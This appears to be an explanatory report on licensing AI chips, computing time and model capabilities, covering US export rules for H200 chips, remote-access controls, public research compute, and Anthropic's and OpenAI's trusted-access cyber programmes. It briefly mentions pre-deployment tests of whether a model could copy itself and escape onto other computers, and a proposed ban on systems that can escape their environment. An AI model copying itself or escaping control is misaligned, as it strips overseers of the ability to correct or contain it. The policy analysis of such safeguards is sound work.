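# Licensing frontier compute and AI model capabilities: permitted uses, flexible uses and auctions

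## What is being licensed, and what does a permitted-use restriction do?

Governments and companies control who may obtain advanced AI chips, computing time and the most capable AI models, and sometimes also limit what recipients may do with them. Both kinds of control usually take the form of a licence, so they are easy to confuse.

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Engineers measure it in chips, chip-hours (one chip working for one hour) or floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication. FLOP measures the total amount of work, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a machine does it.

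Training builds a model by repeatedly adjusting a large set of numbers, initially random, as the training program processes huge quantities of data. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. A single training run takes far more compute than a single answer, but a popular model answers requests from millions of people. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that inference already took up most AI compute. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, so a model can lose the label as better ones appear.

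Regulators look to compute partly because chips are physical. Sastry and colleagues explain that large chip clusters are hard to hide, two companies can't hold the same chip at once, anyone can count operations, and a few firms dominate key steps of chip production. A trained model, by contrast, is a file that is easy to copy.

A licence is permission from a state or an owner to do something that would otherwise be forbidden, usually with conditions. States issue driving licences, and driving without one is an offence. Software licences come from the software's owner, and a customer who breaks the terms risks losing access or being sued. Both kinds of licence exist in AI. A state can license things it does not own, but it normally needs a law to do so. A company can refuse a customer without any statute, but only for things it owns or runs.

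### Five things a licensor can control

Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divided the development of a frontier system into hardware, training and deployment, and argued that policymakers could license each stage. Use restrictions require a further split of hardware into owning and renting, and of deployment into releasing a model and opening up one of its riskier functions.

National governments are responsible for regulating who owns or imports chips. In October 2022 the United States prohibited the sale of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations, and it revised the rules a year later. The controls cover data-centre chips and make exceptions for consumer products such as gaming chips, which is already a rough judgement about use.

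Most AI developers rent computing time from a cloud provider, which is the licensor and decides whom to serve and on what terms. Outside China, the providers are mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. A state can regulate providers, for instance by making them check who their customers are. It can also own computing resources itself. In the American, British and European public computing programmes, a government agency allocates researchers time on taxpayer-funded machines.

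Permission to carry out a large training run is separate from permission to hold the chips, because the same cluster can train one enormous model or a thousand small ones. A state would issue this licence, which has existed mainly as a proposal. The Biden administration came near it with Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which, while in force, required American companies to notify the government of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This requirement was weaker than licensing because companies did not need the government's approval for the run.

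A developer first decides whether to keep a model in-house, offer it through its own service, or publish its weights, the numbers that training produced. Publishing the weights gives up most control over use, since anyone can then download and modify the model. A government could also require its own approval. The United States has no formal federal requirement of this kind. The law firm Alston & Bird noted in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* that President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 expressly disclaimed any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements for AI models. However, the administration restricted some models that same month, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, called the result a "de facto frontier AI licensing scheme".

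A licence requires a developer to wait for permission, whereas a power to block a release lets the developer go ahead unless the government steps in. According to The Straits Times, in *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, the AI company Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in October 2026 that would create a blocking power. The government could stop a model's release or use, with a judge's approval, if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of causing over $1 billion in damage.

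The last thing that can be licensed is a particular capability. One model can draft letters, write software and break into computer networks, and a developer may want to offer the public only the first two. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes roughly this approach for Claude Fable 5, which the company made broadly available while blocking "dual-use" cyber work, meaning work that serves attackers as well as defenders. Security professionals can apply for broader access. An arrangement in which only vetted users get a model or its riskier functions is usually called trusted access, and the developer is the licensor.

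One product can need several of these permissions in a row. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A regulator could instead issue a single licence at the start, with conditions covering every stage, or license only the release and ask then how the model was trained. Smith objects to looking only at the release because some harm can occur earlier. For example, a rival state might steal a model from a badly secured cluster before the developer had applied for permission to sell it.

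### Altman's agency and ControlAI's tiers

The idea of licensing frontier AI reached a wide public at a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023. Senator Kennedy asked the witnesses which two or three reforms they would make. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wanted a new regulator to license every AI project whose capabilities passed a set level, with the power to revoke the licence (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). He also proposed audits by independent experts and safety tests that a model would have to pass before deployment, for example on whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Altman's written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) was a little softer, asking the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold.

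IBM's witness, Ms. Montgomery, disagreed and wanted rules for the use of AI in particular contexts that varied with the risk. Kennedy asked whether she wanted a law under which people could use AI "for these uses but not others." She answered that Congress should define the highest-risk uses, which is much less than listing every permitted use. Senator Hirono doubted that even this would work, since the same tool that writes a joke can also produce material for election fraud, and the hearing did not settle the point.

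*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, sets out a more detailed licensing scheme with three tiers. A developer would need a training licence for any model above 10^25 FLOP, and would have to present plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that proved too dangerous. Cloud providers and data centres operating above 10^17 FLOP/s would need a compute licence, which would require them to track their hardware and know their customers. Developers who build on a licensed model would need an application licence, granted automatically if the application brings no significant gain in capability.

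A data centre running at the compute licence's threshold of 10^17 FLOP/s would take a little over three years to perform 10^25 operations, the threshold for a licensable training run. The compute licence would therefore cover sites that could hardly finish such a run on their own, presumably to stop a developer from splitting one across many small sites. The Biden order's reporting threshold for clusters was a thousand times higher, at 10^20 operations per second.

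Altman's proposal would trigger licensing based on what a model can do, and ControlAI's based on how much computation went into it. Neither trigger depends much on what customers do with the model. ControlAI's outright prohibitions are also mostly about capabilities. They would ban systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, systems that can escape their designated environment, and systems without a worked-out argument that they will stay safe. Its ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems comes close to a use restriction, since it would presumably stop a licensee from using a model for AI research. Otherwise, a hospital, a bank or a games studio could use an approved model largely as it liked.

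Supporters see this as an advantage. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, report the argument that rules aimed at models burden a few developers and leave everyone else free to find uses. They are not persuaded that models are the right target, because a system's capabilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and the compute that runs it, and training thresholds capture neither. They would rather regulate large developers as companies. Sastry and colleagues record an older complaint about licensing, that it raises barriers to competition and lets incumbents capture the regulator. That complaint is about who gets a licence, so it would apply even if the licence allowed every use.

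### Two separate decisions

Allocation determines who gets how much of a scarce resource, while terms of use determine what the holder may do with it. A licence can be strict on one and relaxed on the other. For example, Keep the Future Human, an online essay that proposes global limits on AI compute, describes a metered licence that lets the user perform a fixed amount of training or inference before having to ask again. The meter limits how much computation the user can perform but doesn't restrict what it is used for.

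Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced that April, involved both decisions. Its model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic did not plan to make it generally available. The company allocated access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The term of use was the project's stated purpose, which was to find and fix weaknesses in the partners' own foundational systems and in open-source software.

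A licensor can allocate licences by administrative choice, judging applicants or picking recipients itself, or by auction, in which competing bids determine who gets a licence and at what price. A licensor can also charge for access without holding an auction. Once their free credits run out, Glasswing participants pay $25 per million input tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic selected the participants, and no other organisation could have gained a place by bidding. A seller with spare capacity often needs neither method, because it can post a price and serve whoever pays.

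A narrow licence allows only the uses it names, while a flexible licence allows every use except those it bars. Either kind can cover compute or model capabilities, so there are four combinations.

| | Narrow terms: only the named uses | Flexible terms: every use except those barred |
|---|---|---|
| **Administrative choice** | Anthropic selects organisations and gives them Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws. | Under ControlAI's proposal, a regulator approves a developer's training run and leaves the uses of the model largely open. |
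| **Auction** | A government auctions hours on a public supercomputer, and the winners may use them only for medical research. | A government auctions rights to a set quantity of training compute, and the winners may train any model that the law does not forbid. |

The lower row is hypothetical. If a government made the kind of rights in its right-hand cell countable and perhaps tradable, they would be compute permits.

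Anthropic could have sold the places in Glasswing to the highest bidders and still limited them to defensive use. Or it could have kept the same partners and let them use the model for anything lawful, including drug research. If the objection is that Anthropic favoured large companies, an auction might or might not help, because it would change how places are allocated. It would not help a partner who wants to use the model for chemistry, since the terms would stay the same.

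### Permitted uses and barred uses

A permitted-use restriction bars only the licence holder from uses that would otherwise be lawful, whereas a law against fraud binds everyone, with or without a licence. How much the restriction rules out depends on the rule for unlisted uses.

Suppose a company licenses a model "only for finding flaws in the licensee's own software". The licence plainly allows its security team to scan the payroll system. The team then wants the model to fix a flaw it has found, check a supplier's program before installing it, and translate the manual into Spanish. On a strict reading, the licence permits none of these, because fixing a flaw is not finding one, the supplier's program is not the licensee's own, and the manual is not software. The company would have to ask the licensor for permission.

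A licence could instead allow everything except "attacking systems that belong to others". The repair and the translation would then be allowed without asking the licensor. The supplier's program is less clear, since probing a product for weaknesses can look a lot like the first stage of an attack. A list of barred uses therefore has unclear boundaries too, but any use it leaves out is allowed by default, rather than forbidden as it would be under a list of permitted uses.

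OpenAI relied on a barred list for its general products in 2023. In his testimony, Altman lists violent content, malware, fraud and high-volume political campaigning among the prohibited activities, and concedes that the company cannot anticipate "every beneficial use, potential abuse, or failure". A barred list allows unanticipated uses, both beneficial and abusive, at least until someone amends it, whereas a permitted list would have stopped them.

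Some permitted uses are also narrower than others. "Cyber defence" covers far more than "finding flaws in your own software", for example. Glasswing's permitted use is fairly broad. Its announcement already included penetration testing (simulating an attack to find a system's weaknesses) among the expected uses, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* mentions partners who use the model to write patches and to check software before release. It also suggests rebuilding old programs in safer programming languages, which goes well beyond finding individual flaws.

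A licensor can enforce either kind of list by contract or by technical means. A contract clause depends on the holder's good faith and the licensor's chances of noticing a breach. Anthropic's technical block on cyber work in Fable 5 acts when a user makes a request, but it can also stop people with honest reasons for asking. The company has responded by adding a second licence within the general one. The public can use the model for nearly everything except the blocked work, and since October 6, 2026 qualifying security professionals have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access to the advanced cyber functions.

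## How is access to advanced chips and computing time tied to particular uses?

American export licences carry some of the most detailed conditions that any government places on AI compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, decides who gets them. For years it reviewed applications to sell advanced AI chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it expected to refuse them.

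In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI models, in exchange for a 25% fee paid to the US government, according to the legal news service JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect on January 15, 2026. It moved the H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips to case-by-case review, so officials weigh each application and may still refuse it. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, said in a statement that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions" would strengthen American technology (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

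### What an exporter certifies to sell H200 chips to China

The seller applies for the licence and first reports two figures for the chip. Its "total processing performance" (TPP) must be below 21,000, and its memory bandwidth must be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. TPP is the number of operations the chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The seller also explains any change in the chip's specifications since launch, presumably so that nobody can sell a faster version under an approved name.

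The applicant then certifies that the sale will not delay any order for use in the United States or divert chip factory capacity from American buyers. The rule also caps total exports of a product to China and Macau, measured in processing performance, at half of what American customers have received for domestic use since the product's launch. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers for domestic use, it could export up to 500,000 to China and Macau. This cap applies regardless of how the buyers plan to use the chips.

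The applicant certifies that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence purposes, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. It also certifies that no party to the sale is on the relevant American restricted-party lists, and that nobody on those lists will get remote access to the chips. The applicant does not have to say which model the buyer will train, so the same certification would cover a chatbot, a video-ranking system or a model for finding new drugs.

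When the buyer is a cloud company that will rent the chips out, several conditions extend to its customers. The applicant must obtain a description of how the buyer checks its customers, and give the bureau a list of intended remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent companies are. The applicant must also verify that neither the cloud company nor its customers will pass the weights of a model trained on the chips to an end user whom the application did not disclose, unless the bureau agrees. It must also verify that they will not give a barred party remote access to an algorithm trained on the chips.

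A Chinese cloud company that trained a model on H200s and wanted to publish the weights for anyone to download could not name every recipient in advance. On a plain reading of the limit on weights, it would therefore need the bureau's permission.

Finally, the applicant describes the physical security of the buyer's site and arranges for an independent American laboratory to test a sample from every shipment. The testing must take place in the United States, and exports from any other country still face a presumption of denial. The H200 is made in Taiwan, so the chips have to pass through the United States on their way to China. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes that eligible chips incur a 25% tariff when they enter the country, which is how the government collects its share. This charge on approved sales is fixed, and a company cannot obtain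 a licence by offering more.

### Fresh approvals, breaches and vetting

Under the general Export Administration Regulations, a licence covers the items, end uses and parties described in the application, so a new buyer or a purpose outside that description needs a new approval. The H200 rule adds its own triggers, such as the transfer of weights to an undisclosed user. The bureau can disqualify a testing laboratory at any time. An exporter that relied on that laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until it names another.

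The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind these rules, allows a civil penalty of $300,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. On a $100 million shipment, the fine could reach $200 million. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The bureau can also revoke licences and bar a company from exporting.

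These penalties are easiest to impose on the American seller, which has to vouch for the Chinese buyer's customers and premises. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, lists "certification risk" among the burdens of the new policy. The buyer is harder to fine, although the United States can refuse to let it have any more chips.

Restrictions on users work only if the users are vetted well, and there are reasons to doubt that they are. Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips* relays a New York Times investigation of an approved buyer called New Matrix. Reporters found no staff or office equipment at its listed address, and corporate records tied its owners to a private equity firm under American restrictions. Two analysts thought the company might be a front. The Information's *U.S. Commerce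 Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler pressed his staff to speed up approvals. The two reports suggest that a certification about end users can pass review without anyone having visited the end user, though neither proves that a chip went to a forbidden use.

The H200 licence is therefore flexible in the sense introduced earlier, since an approved civilian buyer may use the chips for almost anything outside weapons and military work. Its rules on who can get chips are unusually strict, at least on paper, and it sets a firm limit on how many leave the United States.

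### How many chips arrived

Washington approved far more chips than Chinese companies received. It cleared sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Reuters reporting cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The New York Times investigation counted dozens of approved companies, apparently including firms that handle or resell the chips. Cybernews, also citing Reuters, reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were approved for more than 400,000 chips in total. That conflicts with James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, which says the limit is understood to be 100,000 per company, or 300,000 for the three. Both figures refer to chips the companies were permitted to buy, not chips delivered.

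On July 14, about six months after the rule took effect, Kessler told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). This was in large part because the Chinese government wanted its technology companies to buy domestic processors and required its own import licences, which it also granted case by case. The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent were made in August. James adds that the companies had to keep most of their American allowance outside the mainland.

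By November, several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while around 600,000 more were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales to China of licensed products from its Hopper chip generation, which includes the H200, for the quarter that ended on October 25. It did not say how much came from the H200. On November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

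The revenue and stored-chip figures cannot describe the same shipments. Dividing $2.4 billion by 600,000 chips gives $4,000 each, a small fraction of an H200's price, so that quarter's sales must exclude most of the stored chips. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American official could therefore count a chip in a Hong Kong warehouse as exported even though no mainland company can use it. By late 2026, tens of thousands of H200s had probably reached mainland users, out of several hundred thousand that Washington had approved.

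Buyers needed permission from both the United States and a second government, and the second government was more restrictive, so the American terms of use never applied to most of the approved chips.

### Renting chips abroad

A company that cannot buy chips can often rent them in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security had previously advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes that guidance as widely cited. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, largely reverses it for big customers from China. The rule aims to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule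 Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that supplies more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. That threshold equals the maximum output of about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule adds together data centres that share resources as one system, so operators cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several sites.

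The threshold is low for frontier training. At 16 bits per operation, 12 million TPP equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. Running at full capacity, a cluster of that size would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the Biden order. The rule therefore covers many customers who could not train a frontier model on the rented chips alone.

The rule restricts users and quantities, but it also permits a particular use through an exemption for "commercial recommender systems". The law firm Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) gives the definition as AI "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content based on users' behaviour, past transactions or the features of the items. The bureau exempts these systems because it considers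 them less of a threat to national security. Companies that rely on the exemption must file reports.

The word "exclusively" makes the exemption very narrow. Suppose a Chinese retailer rents 2,000 H200s in Japan to choose which shoes to show each shopper. The exemption applies regardless of the cluster's size. If the retailer also uses the chips at night to run a chatbot that answers questions about the shoes, it no longer uses them exclusively for recommendations, and the arrangement would seem to need a licence.

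A later change of use can also bring old chips under the rule. Steptoe explains that the bureau treats a switch from an allowed to a restricted use as a transfer within the country, which requires authorisation just as a new shipment does. Chips already installed in a foreign data centre can therefore need fresh approval even if they stay where they are, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out. The duty to seek approval falls on whoever holds the chips, even if that company had no part in the original export, and suppliers have to warn recipients about it. If a data centre refuses to identify its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

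Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". This threat is probably more serious than a fine for a foreign operator that depends on American chips.

The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale notes that the bureau earlier backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress to regulate rented computing. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about past rental deals contestable. The rule is interim and open to public comment until January 19, 2027, so the threshold and the exemption could still change.

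The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if they report monthly. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions involving only preapproved entities. These provisions sort recipients by country and ownership, and the exemptions do not depend on what the recipient intends to compute. The November changes left case-by-case review for the H200 in place.

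### Time on public research computers

In public research programmes, the applicant proposes a purpose and the state supplies computing time for it. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a survey for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, lists the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States and the AI Research Resource (AIRR) in the United Kingdom as programmes built specifically for AI. It distinguishes them from general scientific supercomputers, such as those of the US Department of Energy, and from voucher schemes like India's, in which the state pays for time on a commercial cloud.

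Researchers apply to NAIRR or AIRR for the resources to carry out a particular project. The award is for that project, so its terms are much narrower than those of an H200 licence. Eligibility is also restricted, as Davies and Vipra found that most public programmes mainly serve research communities. Each award provides a limited amount of time on a shared machine.

The state also has more control over computing time than over exported chips. A public operator keeps the hardware and can close an account if a project's purpose changes. The state gives up part of that control when it issues vouchers, because a commercial provider runs the machines and the state has to rely on the conditions it attached to the money. Computing time, unlike chips, can't be stored, so the operator has a good reason to reassign a team's spare hours if it finishes early.

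Tying an award to a project does not determine who benefits from the results. Davies and Vipra worry about "value capture", in which large companies end up with the gains from public spending, and recommend that governments explore conditions on users. A condition could require recipients to publish their results, which would give the public something in return without restricting the choice of project. Their recommendation in February 2025 was still to "explore" such conditions, which suggests that they were not yet common.

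A purpose-bound award achieves less when the recipient has its own computing resources. A company that receives free computing time for medical research can move its own chips from medicine to advertising, so the award in effect supports advertising even if the company uses every public hour for medicine. The problem is smaller for a university group with no other access to a large cluster, which is one argument for restricting both who receives computing time and how they use it.

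### Proposals to steer compute

Sastry and colleagues, whose 2024 paper explained why compute is easy to regulate, also treated its allocation as a policy tool. Governments could direct compute towards beneficial AI development, spread it more evenly between and within countries, change the overall pace of progress, or pool it in a joint international project. Only the first option depends on what the compute is used for, while the others concern who has it and how much there is.

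Steering compute by purpose requires someone to decide in advance which purposes are beneficial. A grant panel may be able to do this for a hundred research projects, but it is much harder for a general-purpose model, which can serve both good and bad purposes. NAIRR and AIRR steer compute in a modest way by giving researchers computing time they might not be able to afford. They don't limit the compute that private developers buy for other purposes.

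A second group of researchers, two of them from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed tying requirements to the amount of compute a user wants, which avoids the need to rank purposes. In *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review*, Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues objected that the British government's review of the country's computing needs, which recommended an AI Research Resource, said almost nothing about responsible use. Under their proposal for tiered access, users who want more compute would have to meet additional requirements, such as demonstrating responsible use or submitting systems to outside review. A doctoral student adapting a small model might need to complete only the ordinary application, while a team that wants most of the machine for a month would have to let outsiders examine what it builds.

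Under this scheme, scrutiny depends on how much compute someone uses, and users may still choose their projects. Its main advantage is that reviewers spend little time on the many small users who are unlikely to build anything dangerous. However, it would bind only people who use the public machine. A company with its own data centre could ignore it, so Whittlestone and colleagues also suggested that the government require companies to report very large training runs, and possibly license them later. For academics, they thought that access to existing private models might be more useful than compute, because it would let them examine frontier systems without training one.

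*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) extends the principle to private developers. Advanced chips are scarce, and a frontier training run requires a huge number of them. A government could therefore allow only developers who submit to oversight to accumulate that many. A company that refused could still run a business on fewer chips, but it could not train a frontier model.

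Oversight would tighten in stages. Developers would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs, later submit risk assessments, and might eventually need prior approval. They would protect model weights better, and auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres were used. Finally, regulators could use independent tests to decide whether a developer may release a risky model. Belfield also proposed an international counterpart in which countries without a certified regulatory regime could not import advanced chips.

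He chose compute as the trigger because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, which is too late if someone can steal the model or if it causes harm during training. A compute threshold also exempts everyone below it, and he expected the rules to affect only a few companies, each doing a frontier run once or twice a year. The scheme restricts who may use compute and how much but, like ControlAI's tiers, leaves the uses of an approved model largely open.

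Belfield concedes that the case weakens if scaling stops improving models, if better algorithms greatly reduce the compute that a capable model needs, or if developers learn to train across scattered sites. The last two would let developers build a dangerous model without gathering enough chips in one place to attract notice. The November rule's provision on linked data centres partly addresses this problem, but it covers only those that operate as a single system.

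The United States has not made its own developers' access to chips depend on safety oversight. It came closest to a worldwide scheme with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted countries into tiers and given approved data centres a special authorisation. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026. The United States now has a quantity threshold like Belfield's, but it does not depend on safety testing. A Chinese developer that rents chips abroad crosses it at about 750 H200s, however carefully it tests its models, while an American developer at home can accumulate any number without showing that it tests its models.

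## How is access to the most capable models tied to particular users and uses?

American developers had similar freedom. Until June 2026 they released models without waiting for the government, and they decided for themselves who could use the riskiest functions. They mainly restricted dual-use cyber work.

OpenAI announced a trusted-access pilot on February 5, 2026, in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), and Anthropic followed in April with Project Glasswing. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. On June 2, Anthropic admitted 150 more organisations, some of them in power, water, healthcare and communications, bringing the total to about 200. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports,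 citing the Financial Times, that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access.

### How trusted access works

Developers block risky requests mainly by training the model to refuse them and by running separate programs, called classifiers, that screen requests for signs of misuse. Under trusted access, the developer checks who an applicant is and what work they do, then loosens some of these blocks for the approved account. The developer might therefore allow a bank's security team to request a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) but block the same request from an ordinary account.

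OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August 10. Daybreak Blue removes the screening of GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, for approved defensive work, but the model still refuses some requests because of its training. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specially for cyber work. OpenAI compared the levels of access on an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or gaining wider privileges on a machine. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with ordinary access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red, completed 95.0%. The test is a poor measure of everyday defensive work, which is Blue's purpose, but the results suggest that nearly all of the advanced offensive help requires Red.

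Anthropic describes its three tiers in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The table gives both companies' terms as of around the beginning of December 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic: Defense Access** | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming suspected flaws |
| **Anthropic: Red Team Access** | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and offensive tools |
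| **Anthropic: Specialized Access** | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| **OpenAI: Daybreak Blue** | Organisations and individuals | Reviewing code, responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking patches |
| **OpenAI: Daybreak Red** | Businesses and other organisations | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits, controlled research on flaws |

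People outside the programmes can still use Anthropic's general models to review code, fix known problems and sort security alerts. The classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or checks on whether an exploit works.

Applicants must provide more evidence for the riskier tiers. For Defense Access, they verify their identity, describe their work and attest to basic account security, and Anthropic aims to reply within two days. A company's own red team (staff who attack their employer's systems to find weaknesses) must also prove that the company runs a security programme, name the team's leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic's target for these applications is two weeks. For Specialized Access, applicants must explain what they cannot do in the tier below, and Anthropic reviews every application "in collaboration with the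 US government". It sets no target response time for this tier.

Each tier is a narrow licence because it lists the kinds of security work that the developer will unblock. Anthropic also bars some uses in every tier, including extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops responding) and the mass destruction of data. A penetration tester with Red Team Access may break into a client's server but may not wipe it, even if the client wants to test its backups.

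The terms also restrict using the models on behalf of others. Anthropic's basic approval covers only the licensee's own code, products and infrastructure. A firm that tests a hospital's network, for example, needs separate approval for that service, and the hospital may receive the finished report but may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. OpenAI lets users test other people's systems if they have explicit authorisation, but bars them from reselling Daybreak access or building it into anything their customers use. It refers companies that want to do either to a separate partner programme.

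Both companies keep wide discretion over whom they admit. Anthropic says it may turn away organisations whose main business is not defence, or which operate where a government could compel them to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These criteria restrict users as a rough substitute for restricting uses, since Anthropic cannot easily track a capability once a contractor passes it on. OpenAI considers, among other things, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", a criterion that large security firms will presumably meet. It also states that no purchase or contract guarantees admission.

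Glasswing's members still benefit from having been selected early. When Anthropic introduced the three tiers in October, it moved them into Specialized Access without reviewing them again for current models. New applicants must show that they have authority to test critical systems, and Anthropic advises most operators of such systems that they don't need this tier.

An organisation that Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence, and Anthropic decides the new application too. It may also narrow or withdraw access it has granted, "in our sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies.

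### OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tightened its terms for GPT-6 Astra. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits without human help. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI planned to offer Astra widely but at first to reserve its advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers, whom it declined to name. Daybreak Blue users would get access to those functions next.

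By November 30 most of them were still waiting. A Blue user could get fewer refusals from Astra only if their organisation also had Red approval, and only users with Red approval could get fewer refusals from the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. An independent researcher with Blue access could use both models, but with the same safeguards as the public. OpenAI had told Blue customers earlier that month that it was working on an extension.

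All three of Anthropic's access tiers, even the one open to individuals, include its Mythos models, and the tier determines which functions Anthropic unblocks. OpenAI varies the model as well as the safeguards, and requires further approval for GPT-6 Cyber, its newest specialised model. An individual researcher doing defensive work can therefore use more of Anthropic's strongest technology than of OpenAI's.

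### The US government's steps from June to August 2026

President Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that the order gives no criteria for choosing the partners.

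The order did not require developers to restrict access, uses or releases. Its statement that it creates no licensing requirement applies only to the section on frontier models, so the Commerce Department kept its existing power over exports, which it used ten days later.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a smaller group. On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter ordering it not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatening civil and criminal penalties (News Times, 2026, citing a copy of the letter obtained by Bloomberg). American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

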